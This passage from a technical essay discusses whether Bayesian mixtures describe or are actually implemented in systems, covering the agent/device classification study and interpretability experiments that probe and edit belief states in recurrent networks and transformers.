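Knowing that a predictor is a universal mixture doesn't determine its weights either. The mixture ξ belongs to the class it sums over, so it is one of its own components. If its own weight is w, halving that weight and multiplying all the others by (1 − w/2)/(1 − w) still gives ξ. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) shows more generally that a universal mixture can be rewritten with suitable weights over any list of the semimeasures that comes from a list of all the machines. The components needn't even involve chance, since according to *Universal Learning Theory* (2011), a mixture over deterministic computable sequences is as rich as one over all the semimeasures,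 because the random ones are averages of deterministic ones.

### Actions that never occur

So far the onlooker has known the agent's complete table. The joint distribution of histories for one agent in one environment gives the onlooker less information. If the agent always pulls L, for example, the distribution contains no prediction for R. One designer's mixture might give R a 1/4 chance of winning and another's might make a win certain, and both would fit the same distribution.

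Baltieri and colleagues make this gap explicit by adding a failure symbol. Their restricted model predicts observations for the actions the agent might take after a given history. After any other action, it returns the failure symbol at that step and every later one. They prove that the joint process completely determines this restricted model. In their hidden-bit example, a model for all possible actions needs infinitely many states, while the restricted model needs five ordinary states and one failure state.

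A designer who wants a real prediction for such an action has to stipulate one, for example by using a prior that gives small weights to additional components. But the choice of components is also a stipulation, and the designer can't use the joint distribution to confirm or correct it.

### Agents and devices

Behaviour alone is therefore compatible with two readings of a mixture. On the *as-if* reading, the mixture is a compact description of what the system does. On the *realist* reading, something inside the system stores the weights and updates them as evidence arrives, which affects what the system does next. The as-if reading requires only that the mixture give the right probabilities, and almost any system satisfies it under some description, as the one-component trick shows. A more demanding as-if reading also depends on whether one kind of description is better than another.

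Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, put this question to an imagined observer. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanics and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. The observer has two mixtures. One is over devices, each a direct rule from histories to action probabilities. The other is over agents, each specified by a utility function and assumed to choose the best action for it most of the time. Write M_D and M_A for the probabilities that the two mixtures give to the system's actions, given its observations. With equal prior weights,

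P(agent | h) = M_A / (M_A + M_D).

The test uses a grid world where a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. These combine into 24 possible situations, which allow about 3 × 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons. Both mixtures allow for occasional deviations. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability each mixture assigns to the observed moves, so a lower number means a better explanation.

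| Behaviour of the triangle | Device mixture | Agent mixture | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads for magenta, then changes to green | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
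| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

For the direct trip to the magenta balloon, the odds in favour of an agent are e^(18.16 − 11.31), or about 940 to 1. For the random moves, the probability of a device is only 0.92, because neither mixture explains them well.

Whether the triangle that changes goals is classified as an agent or a device depends heavily on the observer's choice of mixture. The figure of 30.30 comes from a mixture in which agents may switch goals. If agents must keep one goal, the figure is 92.14, and the same moves are classified as a device's. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective.

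A universal prior would not remove the dependence. For any computable way of turning goals into actions, there is a program of some fixed length c that carries it out. Adding this program to the description of a goal gives the description of a device that behaves exactly like the agent with that goal. The device mixture therefore gives every history at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability the agent mixture does, so the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2ᶜ, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises devices for computation time. They then worry that everything will look like an agent, and propose lowering the agents' prior weights to compensate.

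The method also reveals little about a system's mechanism. One informal example is the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without search. It is a fixed function from board positions to moves, yet "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights. So a high probability of being an agent means that attributing goals to the system is a compact way to predict its behaviour. It isn't evidence that the system represents those goals or calculates how to reach them.

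### Trained networks that behave like Bayesians

Researchers can examine an artificial network's internal workings as well as its behaviour. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps and used a new hidden parameter, such as a coin's bias, drawn from a fixed prior. The training rewarded good predictions or high returns, without explicitly using Bayes' rule. The trained networks' behaviour was nearly indistinguishable from that of the Bayes-optimal solution.

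On average over the prior, the mixture's prediction has the lowest possible logarithmic loss, so the predictions of a network that minimises this loss should approach the mixture's, whatever the network does internally. Mikulik and colleagues therefore also compared the internal states. Machine A simulates machine B if B's states can be mapped to A's so that the same inputs lead to matching states and the outputs agree. They fitted such maps in both directions.

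The Bayes-optimal machine simulated the trained networks well, but the networks did not always simulate it accurately, probably because they kept more information than they needed. For a coin, "heads, tails, heads" and "tails, heads, heads" give the same posterior, so they lead to one state of the Bayes-optimal machine, but they may lead to two states of the network. A map from the network's states to the machine's can merge those two states, but a map in the other direction would have to split one state into two, which no map can do.

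The controls show why such a map is weak evidence on its own. In the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks already matched the Bayes-optimal ones fairly closely. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network sends each history to its own state, in effect memorising its inputs. The fitted map can then do the Bayesian calculation itself. The trained networks differ from the untrained ones in matching the Bayes-optimal outputs as well as the states.

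Later research has found that agents with matching behaviour can have quite different internal states. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks trained by reinforcement learning can reach nearly Bayes-optimal policies without learning compact Bayes-optimal belief states. Adding a module that predicts future inputs brought the internal states closer to those beliefs, even on tasks where networks with and without the module both acted optimally. The module also improved generalisation, and on hard tasks that required seeking information, only the networks with it learned an optimal policy. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that posteriors estimated from the states of ordinary recurrent agents were overconfident. These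 results count against inferring a realist claim from good behaviour. They also show that the claim has content, since it can be false of an agent that acts optimally.

### Reading a posterior from activations

Most of the recent evidence comes from transformers, the networks behind language models. Researchers generate a sequence with a hidden Markov model, a process whose hidden state changes from step to step and affects which symbol comes next. They calculate the posterior over the hidden state, called the belief state, and test whether a linear regression, or probe, can recover it from the network's activations. The belief state plays the role of a mixture's weights. A fixed hidden parameter, such as the number of the lever world, is the special case in which the hidden state never changes.

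Networks trained only on such sequences do contain the belief state, but not in every layer. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), the final layer's activations had the predicted geometry, while an intermediate layer's were markedly different. A network can compute the posterior without performing the usual sequence of Bayesian updates.

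*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) moved the test closer to ordinary language by using a corpus that depended on a hidden variable with eight values. A linear probe recovered a noisy version of the optimal observer's posterior from a model trained on this corpus. In a control model, the probe could predict the variable's current value better than chance but could not recover the posterior.

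*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing open-weight language models. The researchers prompted them with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed, so the language models had to work out the process from the prompt. Probes recovered the belief state with a best R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.83 and 0.99. Shuffling the belief states brought R² close to zero.

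A probe can reach a high R² even if the model does not represent the belief state. Probes scored surprisingly well even on sequences where each letter depended on at most the one before it, so the evidence is how far a score exceeds those on such controls. A model might also represent only the probabilities of the next letter. In one family of processes, these probabilities determine the belief state exactly, and no linear probe can tell which of the two the model represents. In two other families, the activations contained more information about the belief state than the next-letter probabilities could explain.

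To test whether the models use this information, Balcells and colleagues replaced the activations at the last ten positions with ones that encoded a different belief state. When they did so in the last third of the layers, the models' predictions moved to those that the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief state had no such effect. But every belief state implies next-letter probabilities, and these might account for the change. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief state affects predictions beyond the next letter. They also selected processes that the models predicted well, so their results don't show how often language models have such states.

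Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, come closest to the subject of I/O models, because they study sequences produced by two systems that respond to each other. They prove that any joint process can be written as two systems in a feedback loop, so being able to describe a process this way is no evidence that there are two systems. If the two start out independent, however, an observer who sees every symbol can keep a separate posterior for each. Separate posteriors need far fewer dimensions than a joint one, 40 instead of 59,048 for five agents of the kind they used, connected in a ring.

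Small transformers trained on these sequences used the compact form, with separate posteriors. With three or more agents, the number of dimensions that held most of the variation in their activations was almost exactly what this form would produce. With two agents, Ehrlich and colleagues could overwrite the belief about one without changing the belief about the other, and the predictions moved about 98% of the way to the Bayesian answer. Not every process they tried allowed such editing. The joint and separate forms make identical predictions, so they can be distinguished only by looking inside the network. The same process may also split into interacting systems in several ways, and it is unknown which split a network will use.

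These editing experiments support a realist reading better than behaviour or probes do. They show that a network has a state that varies with the evidence as a posterior should, and that changing this state changes the output accordingly. But they don't show what the state represents. Suppose a network that predicts coin tosses stores the numbers of heads and tails. Editing these to five heads and one tail would change its predicted probability of heads to 6/8, as the rule of succession requires. With one added to each, however, those numbers are both the parameters of a posterior over biases and the contents of a Pólya urn.

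A forced outcome could help to show whether a network represents a hidden bias or an urn. If it represents a hidden bias and has learned to distinguish tossed coins from coins placed by hand, a head that someone placed should leave its stored state unchanged. If it represents an urn, a red ball that someone picked should change the state just as a randomly drawn one would. For an agent, the corresponding test is whether its own actions change the state before the environment has responded.
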